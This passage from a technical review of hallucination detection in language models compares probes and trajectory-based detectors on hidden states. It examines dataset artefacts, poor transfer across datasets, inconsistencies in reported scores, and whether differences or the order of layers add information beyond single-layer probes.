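The adapters let one detector learn from several language models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on three models' answers to questions from five datasets, for 15 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the best earlier method in their main comparison on 14 of the 15, by 0.005 to 0.071 in AUROC. Some of this advantage comes from the larger training set. When they trained a separate ACT-ViT for each combination, it still beat the best single-position probe on 11 of the 15. A simpler network that received the same shrunken grid often lost to a single-position probe, so more input helps only if the detector can use it well.

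The transfer tests are less demanding than they sound. To test ACT-ViT on an "unseen" dataset, the researchers left out one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and trained on the other 14, which still included the other two models' answers to questions from the same dataset. ACT-ViT beat the best measure based on output probabilities in 13 of 15 cases, but the researchers didn't compare it with a probe trained on the same model's other datasets. They write that standard probes can't be used this way, although Damirchi and colleagues and Suresh and colleagues both tested probes on datasets the probes weren't trained on.

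In another test, the researchers trained ACT-ViT on two language models, then froze its vision transformer and fitted only a new adapter for the third model. It beat the earlier methods in 13 of 15 cases. This is good evidence that the detector can reuse what it learned from other models, but fitting the adapter still required labelled answers from the new model on the dataset being tested.

### Differential equations along the tokens

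*HD-NDEs* (2025) presents a detector based on neural differential equations, in which a trained network sets the velocity of a moving point. A numerical solver computes the point's path, and a classifier uses that path to predict whether a statement is false. In one version, each new entry in the data moves the point, and another version adds random noise.

The detector takes one hidden state per token, normally from the last layer, and processes these states in order from the first token of the text to the last. Its results therefore provide no evidence about movement through the layers, although the paper cites theories that treat a transformer's layers as steps in solving a differential equation.

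The detector reads supplied statements and answers. Its largest gains over probes, averaging more than 14 points of AUROC, were on pairs of true and false statements that differ by only a few words. The gains also carried over to a new topic. After training on statements about companies, scientific facts and cities, the detector's three versions scored 0.796 to 0.843 on statements about inventions, while the probes scored 0.654 to 0.694.

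However, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the opposite version of each statement, for example turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". If many of the false statements contain an added "not", a detector that reads every token could learn to detect negation, and this cue would work on any topic. A probe on the last token would detect it less easily. On four question-answering datasets, where the researchers chose right and wrong answers with very different wording, the probes did almost as well as the new detector.

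## Can the signal tell grounded from ungrounded text?

Most of the detectors so far predict whether an answer is correct. Detecting whether a text is grounded in its source is easier in one way, because the source is in the prompt and the fact doesn't have to be stored in the model. Probes can do this well on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. They do much worse on other datasets, and some of the best scores come from shortcuts in the test data.

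### Probes trained on another model's verdicts

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues had Llama-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD v2. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so the right response is to decline. They recorded the hidden states from all 32 layers as the model generated its answers.

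No person labelled the responses. The researchers used automatic signals instead, an approach called weak supervision:

1. A response counts as grounded if it contains a reference answer word for word.
2. If it doesn't, a sentence encoder compares it with the reference answers, and a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 counts as grounded.
3. If the question has no answer in the passage, only a response that declines to answer counts as grounded. The program looks for phrases such as "not stated".
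4. Separately, Mistral-7B-Instruct reads the passage, the question and the response, and judges whether the passage fully supports the response.

The probes learn only from Mistral's verdicts. The researchers used 10,500 responses to develop five designs and 5,000 others to test them.

| Design | How it combines the hidden states | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | one average over all layers and tokens | 0.744 |
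| M1 | one average per layer, scored separately and added up | 0.807 |
| M2 | attention across all layers and tokens at once | 0.849 |
| M3 | attention among the tokens of each layer, then among the layers | 0.858 |
| M4 | attention among the layers for each token, then among the tokens | 0.829 |

Keeping the layers apart instead of averaging them raised the AUROC by 0.06. Letting layers and tokens interact added as much as 0.05 more, but M1 averages over the tokens and the later designs don't, so the extra gain could come from reading individual tokens rather than from combining layers. A design with attention among the tokens of a single layer would help separate the two explanations, but all five designs use every layer. The order of the two best designs is also uncertain, since M2 was slightly ahead of M3 in cross-validation.

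The scores appear to measure agreement with Mistral rather than with human judgement. A response such as "not enough information" can also count as grounded, so a probe could score much better just by telling refusals from answers, without checking anything against the passage. The researchers compared the probes with four measures of text similarity, which scored only 0.41 to 0.42, or about 0.58 to 0.59 with the sign reversed. None of these measures learns from labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier trained on the responses' words would do.

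The separate test set matters here. On a sample from the development data, M0 scored 0.953, far above its 0.744 on new responses.

### A control that never sees the model

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. Their own detector, DRIFT, averages the hidden states at each of four layers, subtracts these averages from one another in pairs, and gives the differences to a linear probe.

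Four of the datasets supply ready-made answers. In this setup, the prompt contains both a right and a wrong answer, so a detector might succeed by comparing their wording. To measure this risk, the researchers built a control called TxtEmb that has no access to any language model:

score = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Tf-idf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The cosine between two such lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. On HaluEval, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98.

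The published formula gives one number per pair of answers, but a detector needs one per answer. The software presumably compares each answer with the reference. If so, a near-perfect score is unsurprising, because the right answer may be the reference itself. The control then shows that wording is enough to tell the two answers apart when both are available. It doesn't show that wording is enough to identify a wrong answer on its own, although that is plausible too, because *HaluEval* (2023) prompted ChatGPT to write the wrong answers.

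A second experiment gives better evidence of an artefact. When the researchers ran DRIFT on freshly generated answers to HaluEval questions, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because a model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect than mistakes written on request. Either way, the original 0.96 is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in practice.

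The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is the single-layer probe from earlier comparisons, and "activation variance" is a probe that uses how much the hidden states vary across ten fresh completions of the same prompt.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (text only) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
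| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| HalluShift | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The artefact doesn't help every method. SAPLMA scores close to chance on HaluEval, perhaps because it uses only the last token, while DRIFT averages over the whole answer and so retains more of its wording. HalluShift's low scores don't fully test the method, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as a single cosine distance between two layers, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network on many features.

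### HaluBench and RAGTruth

The other two datasets contain responses that language models wrote freely. HaluBench covers questions from several domains, and an automatic judge from Patronus AI supplies the labels. Supervised probes did well on it, with DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaging 0.88 across the twelve models. Joining the hidden states from several layers worked as well as subtracting them.

Two results suggest that HaluBench's good and bad answers differ in a coarse way. Detection worked as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set. The size of the examined model also made little difference. DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.900 with both Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-72B. Probes this easy to train may be detecting a general property of the text.

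RAGTruth is the stricter test of grounding. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected almost 18,000 responses to three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages
- summarizing news articles
- describing a restaurant or other business from structured data

Two annotators marked the unsupported parts of each response, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses when each was judged as a whole. A true statement that is missing from the source still counts as a hallucination.

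On this dataset, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, and most other methods were also near 0.5. But the test was small, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu held out only a fifth of their 500 responses for it. With about 100 responses in these proportions, random guessing would score between 0.38 and 0.62 95% of the time, so the test could easily miss a weak signal.

Llama-3.3-70B, the only model that the researchers examined on RAGTruth, didn't write the responses either. Niu and colleagues collected them from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama 2 chat models. Because Llama-3.3-70B was an observer model, its scores can't show whether a model's hidden states contain a signal while it writes.

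The same probably applies to HaluBench. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) describes the related training data for Patronus AI's Lynx detector as annotated responses from various language models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also got the hidden states by running each model on a prompt with a response already attached.

### Transfer between the six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six. The table's rows are training sets and its columns are test sets.

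| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
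| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

The 30 transfers to a different dataset average 0.50, and 21 of them score between 0.45 and 0.55. The best, from HaluEval to HaluBench, scores 0.725. Three others, all tested on HaluBench, score far below 0.5. A probe trained on RAGTruth scores 0.307 there, which would be 0.693 with the sign reversed. That probe separates HaluBench's good answers from its bad ones to some extent, but ranks them in reverse.

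### Numbers that disagree

The paper contains several contradictions, and two of them affect its main conclusions. In the first, Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none was significantly better than chance, but their results table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for a method called PRISM. If the 0.78 is right, the dataset is not the unsolved problem they describe. Activation variance would be the best method on it by a wide margin, although it measures how much new completions differ rather than anything about the response being judged.

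The second concerns the text-only control on HaluBench. A figure gives its AUROC on the two freely written datasets as about 0.50, while the table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. The 0.77 is probably correct, because an appendix reports that DRIFT's 0.915 is 0.144 higher than the control. If so, HaluBench has a stronger wording cue than MedHallu or TruthfulQA, and its results partly reflect the artefact. The probes still beat the control by a clear margin.

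Other discrepancies make the individual scores less reliable:

- DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main table and 0.89 in an appendix.
- In the transfer table, DRIFT scores 0.640 when trained and tested on HaluEval and 0.804 on HaluBench, compared with 0.96 and 0.91 in the main table.
- The researchers describe the transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench as staying within one type of dataset, although they classify the two as different types.
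- They treat any score within 0.05 of the control as an artefact, yet list DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval as the best artefact-free result, only 0.02 below the control.
- The confidence interval for DRIFT on HaluBench, 0.889 to 0.938, is about as narrow as 500 test examples would give, and too narrow for 100.

The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 compares two runs of the same detector, but the 0.640 in the transfer table makes even the 0.96 uncertain. An earlier study of RAGTruth supports the broad finding that DRIFT transfers poorly.

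### A detector that knows only the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task in RAGTruth helps predict whether a response contains a hallucination. In the dataset, 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions contain one, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Their "naïve classifier" labels every business description as hallucinated and everything else as grounded, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.71 without using the response's text.

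ReDeEP, then the leading detector based on a model's internals, scored 0.73 on the same responses. It combines the model's attention to the source with a measure of how much the feed-forward blocks change its predictions. It did much worse within single tasks, scoring 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The combined score can be higher than all three because most pairs in the full test set contain responses from different tasks. A detector can rank many of these pairs correctly by giving business descriptions higher scores than other texts.

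Hidden states make it easy to recognize which task the model was given. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a linear probe on the last layer detected those prompts perfectly.

A modest signal remained within each task. Linear probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states scored 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on business descriptions and 0.64 on summaries. Llama-2-7B had written the responses itself, so these scores are better estimates of how well probes would work during live generation than the near-chance scores from Llama-3.3-70B, which read responses it had not written.

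Even this signal didn't transfer. A linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on another. Five detectors tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. Salehmohamed's probes, which were trained on SQuAD, reached 0.86 on responses to its questions. Such responses can therefore carry a learnable signal, but detectors don't seem to learn it from RAGTruth.

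Some of the failure may come from the labels rather than the hidden states. In RAGTruth, human annotators mark any unsupported detail in responses that average over 100 words. For SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare short answers with a reference. A probe that learned RAGTruth's criterion perfectly could still do badly on SQuAD.

### The first wrong token

A label for a whole response can also hide a signal that appears at only a few tokens. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, compared hallucinated and grounded tokens in RAGTruth. They first recomputed each of the four open-weight models' output probabilities for the responses it had written.

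The entropy of the output probabilities separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from grounded tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, every measure was only slightly better than guessing. When a summary invents a name, for example, many continuations are possible before the name's first token, so the probabilities are spread out. Once the model has written "Jør", the rest of "Jørn" is easy to predict, whether or not the source mentions such a person.

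High entropy may mark the start of any specific detail, though, including a correct one. A better test would compare the first tokens of invented names and numbers with those of names and numbers that appear in the source. Results also varied a lot between responses. The study used output probabilities rather than hidden states, so it shows where a signal might be found but not that a trajectory contains it. Snel and Oh suggest studying hidden states next.

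The finding suggests one reason averages over a response perform poorly. If a 130-token response contains one hallucinated passage of five tokens, that passage makes up less than 4% of the tokens averaged, and the most informative token makes up less than 1%.

### How far the text alone goes

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, also judges RAGTruth responses word by word but uses none of the writing model's internals. The detector computes 33 numbers for each word, from three sources:

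- the text itself, including whether the word or phrase appears in the source
- a separate model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence
- a small language model, TinyLlama, that measures how surprising the word is

A recurrent network then reads these numbers in both directions along the response. It reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a linear classifier that scored each word separately. In a single run, the 20 text features alone gave 0.832, so the two extra models added little.

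Word order mattered. The same network scored 0.791 when Itkin trained and tested it on shuffled words. Hallucinated words come in runs. The next word is hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated word, but only 0.6% of the time after a grounded one. A network that detects one suspicious word can therefore raise the scores of its neighbours. This is evidence that order along the token axis is useful, but the benefit comes from the way annotated hallucinations cluster in the text rather than from movement through the layers.

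Itkin also tested hidden states from two of the models that wrote the responses.

| Input to the detector | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, linear probe | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Hidden states, recurrent network | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| 33 external features, recurrent network | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Both, recurrent network | 0.748 | 0.793 |

These hidden states came from four layers. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, a weighted mix of all 32 layers scored 0.52 with one kind of network and 0.56 with another, while the external features scored 0.75. The hidden states were not a usable signal here because they predicted the labels worse than the text did.

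Itkin's conclusion that the model doesn't "know" when it is hallucinating goes further than the evidence. The combined detector received 16,384 numbers from the hidden states along with the 33 features. Extra inputs can lower a score by making a network harder to train, even when they contain useful information. The weighted mix also blends the layers into one vector, so it can't capture a pattern in how the hidden states change from layer to layer.

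The external detector keeps most of its accuracy on responses from models it wasn't trained on. When Itkin left one of the six models out of training and tested on its responses, the average AUROC was 0.808. The detector does less well on a new dataset, scoring 0.634 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA, another set of annotated responses, so poor transfer is not limited to detectors that use hidden states.

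### Why the RAGTruth scores differ

The published scores for RAGTruth range from guessing to well above 0.8, partly because the studies ask different questions of the same dataset.

| Study | What the detector reads | What it scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, DRIFT | hidden states of an outside reader | whole responses | 0.47 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, naïve classifier | the task type | whole responses, all tasks | 0.71 |
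| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | the writer's hidden states | whole responses, all tasks | 0.80 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | the writer's hidden states | whole responses, one task at a time | 0.64–0.69 |
| Snel and Oh, entropy | the writer's output probabilities | first hallucinated tokens | nearly 0.8 |
| Itkin, linear probe | the writer's hidden states | every word | 0.54–0.57 |
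| Itkin, recurrent network | the text and outside models | every word | 0.84 |

The mix of tasks probably explains much of the gap between the first row and the third. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, which suggests that it leaves out the business descriptions. The smaller class makes up 31% of the sample, which is closer to the share of responses with hallucinations in those two tasks (29%) than in all of RAGTruth (43%). Without the business descriptions, a probe can't gain from recognizing the task.

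A detector can also score well by recognizing which model wrote an answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates on the question-answering task from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Based on the counts that Niu and colleagues published for all six models, a detector given only the name of the model that wrote each answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.73 on this task. A high score on answers from several models may therefore come from recognizing GPT-4's style. Testing on one model's answers at a time, as Dubanowska and colleagues did, removes this shortcut.

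It also makes DRIFT's 0.47 harder to explain. If the sample included all six writers, a probe that only recognized their styles should have beaten guessing. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, also used models to read text that other models wrote, and they beat ReDeEP's 0.73 by 7 to 10 points, so reading another model's text doesn't by itself explain DRIFT's failure. They trained on 72,135 examples from five datasets, whereas DRIFT had 400 examples from RAGTruth and nearly 50,000 input numbers. Too little training data is a likely cause, so the near-chance scores are weak evidence that the hidden states contain nothing useful.

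A fairer test would have each model write its own responses and would report every task separately. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using the same procedure to test 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including RAGTruth. Access to a model's internals raised the best scores but didn't improve results reliably, and the results depended on the task and the model. However, the new responses needed new labels, which came from GPT-4o-mini instead of RAGTruth's human annotators.

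## Does the movement matter, or only the use of several layers?

When a trajectory detector beats a one-layer probe, there are several possible reasons. TaT, for example, uses every layer, replaces the hidden states with displacements and processes them in order, while the linear probe it competes with uses one state from one layer. The idea that movement matters therefore combines three claims that need separate tests:

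- Several layers predict the label better than the best single layer.
- Differences between layers predict it better than the hidden states of those layers.
- The order of the layers helps, beyond what each layer contains.

### One layer or several

Within a single dataset, combining layers usually helps a little. CH-Wang and colleagues found that an ensemble of probes on many layers did slightly better than the best single-layer probe, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the best single layer scored 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.898 on HaluBench, and the four layers used by their detector, DRIFT, scored 0.729 and 0.915 together. However, DRIFT uses differences between layers, which a single layer can't provide, so the comparison changed the kind of input as well as the number of layers. SAPLMA, which uses only the last token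 at one layer, scored 0.751 and 0.911 on the same model.

Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They gave three models of seven or eight billion parameters supplied answers from three datasets and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. Their method, LayerMix, combines the layers in three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on each layer and score it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing.
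2. Keep the five layers with the best scores.
3. Average the five probes' predictions.

LayerMix had an average AUROC of 0.954, and a probe on the best single layer had 0.952. The five layers were usually neighbours, such as layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, so they probably contain much the same information. Averaging the predictions of all the layers lowered the score to 0.944.

LayerMix is useful mainly because nobody has to know the best layer in advance. Always choosing the middle layer gives 0.941, and always choosing the last gives 0.918. LayerMix doesn't measure movement, because it averages five predictions, and their order doesn't change the average. It beat CLAP, which uses attention to weight the layers and scored 0.928 on the same hidden states. That comparison slightly favours LayerMix, because it trained on four-fifths of the data and CLAP on two-thirds. CLAP was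 also designed for answers that the model writes itself.

Using several layers seems to help more on new benchmarks. Damirchi and colleagues trained variants of TaT on one benchmark and tested them on others. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on those other benchmarks.

| Detector | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
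| TaT | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| TaT, middle layer only, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| TaT, all layers, last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| TaT with hidden states instead of displacements | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Order-blind network on displacements | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

TaT did no better than the linear probe when it had only the middle layer, even though it could use every token. It beat the probe by 3.2 and 5.1 points when it had all the layers but only the last token. Choosing a better layer for the probe would not have closed this gap. After training on ARC-Easy, the other tokens added almost nothing to the last one, so nearly all of TaT's lead came from using several layers. After training on ARC-Challenge, the other tokens added 5.6 points.

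Most of TaT's original lead over the probe came from StoryCloze and BoolQ. Damirchi and colleagues report only averages for the variants, so the same two benchmarks may account for much of the difference between the rows.

### What subtraction does to a linear probe

A linear probe on two hidden states can compute their difference itself, and the same holds for more layers. If a probe gives the two displacements between three layers the weights w(1) and w(2), its score is

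w(1) · [h(2) − h(1)] + w(2) · [h(3) − h(2)]

Collecting the terms for each layer gives

−w(1) · h(1) + [w(1) − w(2)] · h(2) + w(2) · h(3)

Every linear probe on differences is therefore also a linear probe on the hidden states joined end to end.

The reverse isn't true. The three sets of weights in the second formula, −w(1), w(1) − w(2) and w(2), always add up to zero, so no probe on differences can reproduce a probe on joined states whose weights don't. The differences lose anything that is the same at every layer, because adding one fixed vector to all three states leaves every difference unchanged.

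A linear probe trained on the differences between layers therefore can't beat one trained on the joined states, given unlimited training data from the same source as the test data. The same holds for any network flexible enough to do the subtraction itself. Differences can help only if they make the probe easier to fit or remove content that would mislead it on new data.

An invented example shows how subtraction can help. Suppose one coordinate holds information about a statement's topic, with a value of −3, 0 or 3 at layer 10. Layer 11 keeps that value for true statements and adds 2 to it for false ones. Subtracting the layer 10 value from the layer 11 value then gives 0 for true statements and 2 for false ones, whatever the topic.

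| | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | −3, 0, 3 | −3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| False statements | −3, 0, 3 | −1, 2, 5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The difference separates the statements perfectly because the topic cancels out. A probe on both layers can do equally well with weights of −1 and 1, but it has to learn from examples that the weights should be equal and opposite. Learning this is easy with two numbers and much harder with 4,096 coordinates per layer and a few hundred labelled answers.

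Whether subtraction helps depends on where the information is. If false statements had the extra 2 at both layers, the difference between the layers would always be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5, while either layer alone would still score 0.67.

Subtraction also changes what a probe learns when training penalizes large weights, as it usually does. A probe on hidden states can use the content of layer 14 with one set of weights, but a probe on displacements has to repeat those weights for each of the 14 steps leading to that layer, which makes a penalty on squared weights 14 times as large. The repeated weights recover the layer's content apart from the embedding, but the penalty makes training less likely to find them.

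DRIFT makes the input larger without adding much information. It computes the difference in hidden states between every pair of its four layers, which gives six differences, but the three between neighbours among the four determine the rest. For example, the difference between the first and last layers is the sum of those three. Half of the 49,152 numbers in the differences for Llama-3.3-70B are therefore redundant for a linear probe. DRIFT also adds a length and a cosine for each pair, 12 numbers in all, which a linear probe can't compute from the hidden states.

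### Differences compared with hidden states

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested how much subtraction contributes by using DRIFT-concat, which joins the hidden states instead of subtracting them. The table shows AUROCs averaged over twelve models.

| Detector | Input | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | one layer, last token | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT | differences between four layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
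| DRIFT-concat | three layers joined | 0.718 | 0.883 |

On TruthfulQA, joined states did better than differences for all twelve models. On HaluBench, they did better for eight models, worse for three and the same for one, with an average lead of only 0.004. Joined states covered one fewer layer, but they also gave the probe half as many numbers, which makes fitting easier. Subtraction therefore brought no benefit here, but this doesn't show that the differences contain less information.

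Most of the joined states' 0.012 lead over SAPLMA on TruthfulQA comes from Qwen3-32B, for which the researchers had to extract the hidden states a second time after numerical errors. Without that model, the lead is 0.003.

Lee and colleagues found a larger disadvantage for differences. A probe on the differences between neighbouring layers scored 0.810, compared with 0.952 for a probe on a single well-chosen layer. But a probe on three joined layers scored only 0.870, even though one of them was the middle layer, which scores 0.941 by itself. The probe could have reached 0.941 with zero weight on the other two layers, so the drop must come from fitting too many weights. The difference probe had even more weights to fit, so its low score probably has the same cause.

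Two of their other tests used very few numbers. One fitted a curve to the lengths of a token's hidden states across the layers and summarized it in 12 numbers, which gave an AUROC of 0.773. The other used length ratios and cosines between neighbouring layers, which gave 0.798. Simple measures of the path can therefore separate true from false supplied answers fairly well when a trained probe combines them, but using one layer works better.

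TaT's results on new benchmarks are mixed. In the table of TaT variants, hidden states scored 4.3 points higher than displacements after training on ARC-Challenge, the two were almost equal after ARC-Easy, and displacements scored 7.0 points higher after OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that OpenBookQA differs because its prompts include a relevant fact before the question. The hidden states contain much of this added text, so a detector may learn to rely on it and then fail on benchmarks without it. This fits the algebra, since subtraction removes content that stays the same across layers. But the explanation is based on one training set, and displacements lead by only 0.8 points on average across all three.

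Better evidence that movement matters comes from reasoning that models wrote themselves. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two models answer medical questions in numbered steps and tried to detect steps with factual errors. Their detector, PULSE, computes the same scaled distances and angles between layers as Chain-of-Embedding, but for each step separately and without the earliest layers. It passes these values to a small trained network instead of averaging them. The network receives 36 numbers per step for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for Llama-3.1-8B.

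They compared PULSE with ReProbe, which joins the hidden states of all the layers. Both detectors trained on medical exam questions.

| Model and test questions | ReProbe | PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, same medical dataset | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same medical dataset | 0.743 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology questions from another benchmark | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology questions from another benchmark | 0.741 | 0.793 |

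PULSE's lead was at most 0.01 on the familiar dataset and about 0.05 on the new one. Lengths and angles may carry over better to new data because they leave out the directions in which a hidden state represents particular topics. PULSE also has far fewer parameters to fit. The untrained distance score CoE-C reached 0.726 on Llama's biology answers, so some of the signal was available without labels.

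The experiment compares lengths and angles with the states themselves. It doesn't test whether the order of the layers matters, although Zhao and colleagues credit the improvement to that order. ReProbe's joined states also have fixed positions, so its network can learn which numbers come from which layer.

### A mean shift within one layer

Lee and colleagues also asked why a simple probe on one layer does so well. They averaged the hidden states of the true answers and of the false answers, and called the difference between the two averages the mean shift, δ. If the averages were (1, 4) and (3, 4), the mean shift would be (2, 0), and the first coordinate of an answer's hidden state would help predict whether the answer is false.

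They then scored answers with different parts of the hidden state:

| Input to a linear classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| The full hidden state | 0.928 |
| The full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| The hidden state with δ removed | 0.499 |

They subtracted each state's component along δ. Detection fell to chance, and they take this as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary.

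For a linear classifier, however, this result follows almost automatically. Removing δ gives the true and false answers the same average, and logistic regression, the classifier used here, then fits its training data best with every weight at zero. That would happen even if a nonlinear classifier could still separate the two groups perfectly.

The removal test also doesn't show that the other directions are useless. In the invented example with layers 10 and 11, the mean shift lies entirely in layer 11. Removing layer 11 leaves an AUROC of 0.5, but adding layer 10 to layer 11 raises the score from 0.67 to 1, because the probe can use layer 10 to cancel the variation the two layers share. Other coordinates of the same layer can serve the same purpose, which would explain how the full hidden state raises the score from 0.834 to 0.952. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which estimates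 the shared variation, reached 0.920, closing 73% of that gap.

Direct comparisons with nonlinear probes are better evidence that the signal is linear. In Lee's tests, a small neural network on the best layer never differed from the linear probe by more than 0.002. Aiersilan found differences of at most 0.01 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. So on supplied answers from a familiar dataset, a linear probe on one layer reaches an AUROC of about 0.95, which leaves a trajectory detector little room to do better.

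Lee and colleagues also tested whether the mean shift affects the model's answers. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, they added a vector along δ to the hidden state while the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose when they pushed the state away from the false answers and fell when they pushed it towards them, with a total range of 5.8 percentage points. Ten random directions had no consistent effect.

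So the direction influences the model's choices, at least in this model and on this dataset. It might still represent something other than truth. If TruthfulQA's correct answers tend to be more cautious than its wrong ones, for example, a direction for cautious wording could have the same effect. The researchers describe the experiment as a pilot.

### Does the order of the layers add anything?

Damirchi and colleagues tested whether the order of the displacements matters by replacing TaT's LSTM with a network that ignores order. This network processes each displacement separately, averages the results and classifies the average. On new benchmarks, it scored 3.6 to 6.1 points lower than TaT but 1.8 to 7.6 points higher than the linear probe.

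The order-blind network has no information about which layer or token a displacement comes from, so it averages the question and the answer together. An LSTM can learn to give more weight to the end of the sequence, because the answer always comes after the question. TaT's advantage may therefore come from using the answer's position rather than from following movement through the layers.

The network also seems to have trained badly on ARC-Challenge, where the gap was largest. It got 68.7% of that benchmark's own questions right, while the linear probe got 75.3%. It scored slightly higher than TaT on ARC-Easy's own questions.

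A better test would keep the LSTM and retrain it on shuffled layers, but the kind of shuffling matters. A formula in *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), a study of image models, makes the difference clear. Let T be the ordered path, B the same states without their order, and A the label. The information that the path provides about the label then has two parts:

I(A; T) = I(A; B) + I(A; T | B)

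The last term is the information that comes from order alone. Swapping layers 5 and 20 in every example loses no information, because the swap can be reversed, and a retrained detector can learn the new arrangement. If the detector does as well as before, it may still depend on knowing which layer is which. Shuffling the layers differently at random for each example is a stronger test, because the detector can't learn a single rule for reversing the shuffles.

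Even then, a powerful network might be able to recover the order of a shuffled set from length alone, because hidden states grow longer with depth. In that case, the last term of the formula is close to zero, and order adds almost nothing in the strict sense. The order could still make the information easier for a small detector to use, and retraining on shuffled layers would measure that benefit.

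No published study appears to have done this with the layers of a language model. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) describes the right kind of control, but for a path that follows changes as the sentence context grows. The researchers shuffled the order of each trajectory separately and retrained their classifier. They reasoned that a classifier relying on a simple cue, such as the word "that" appearing in one group of sentences, should do about as well after shuffling.

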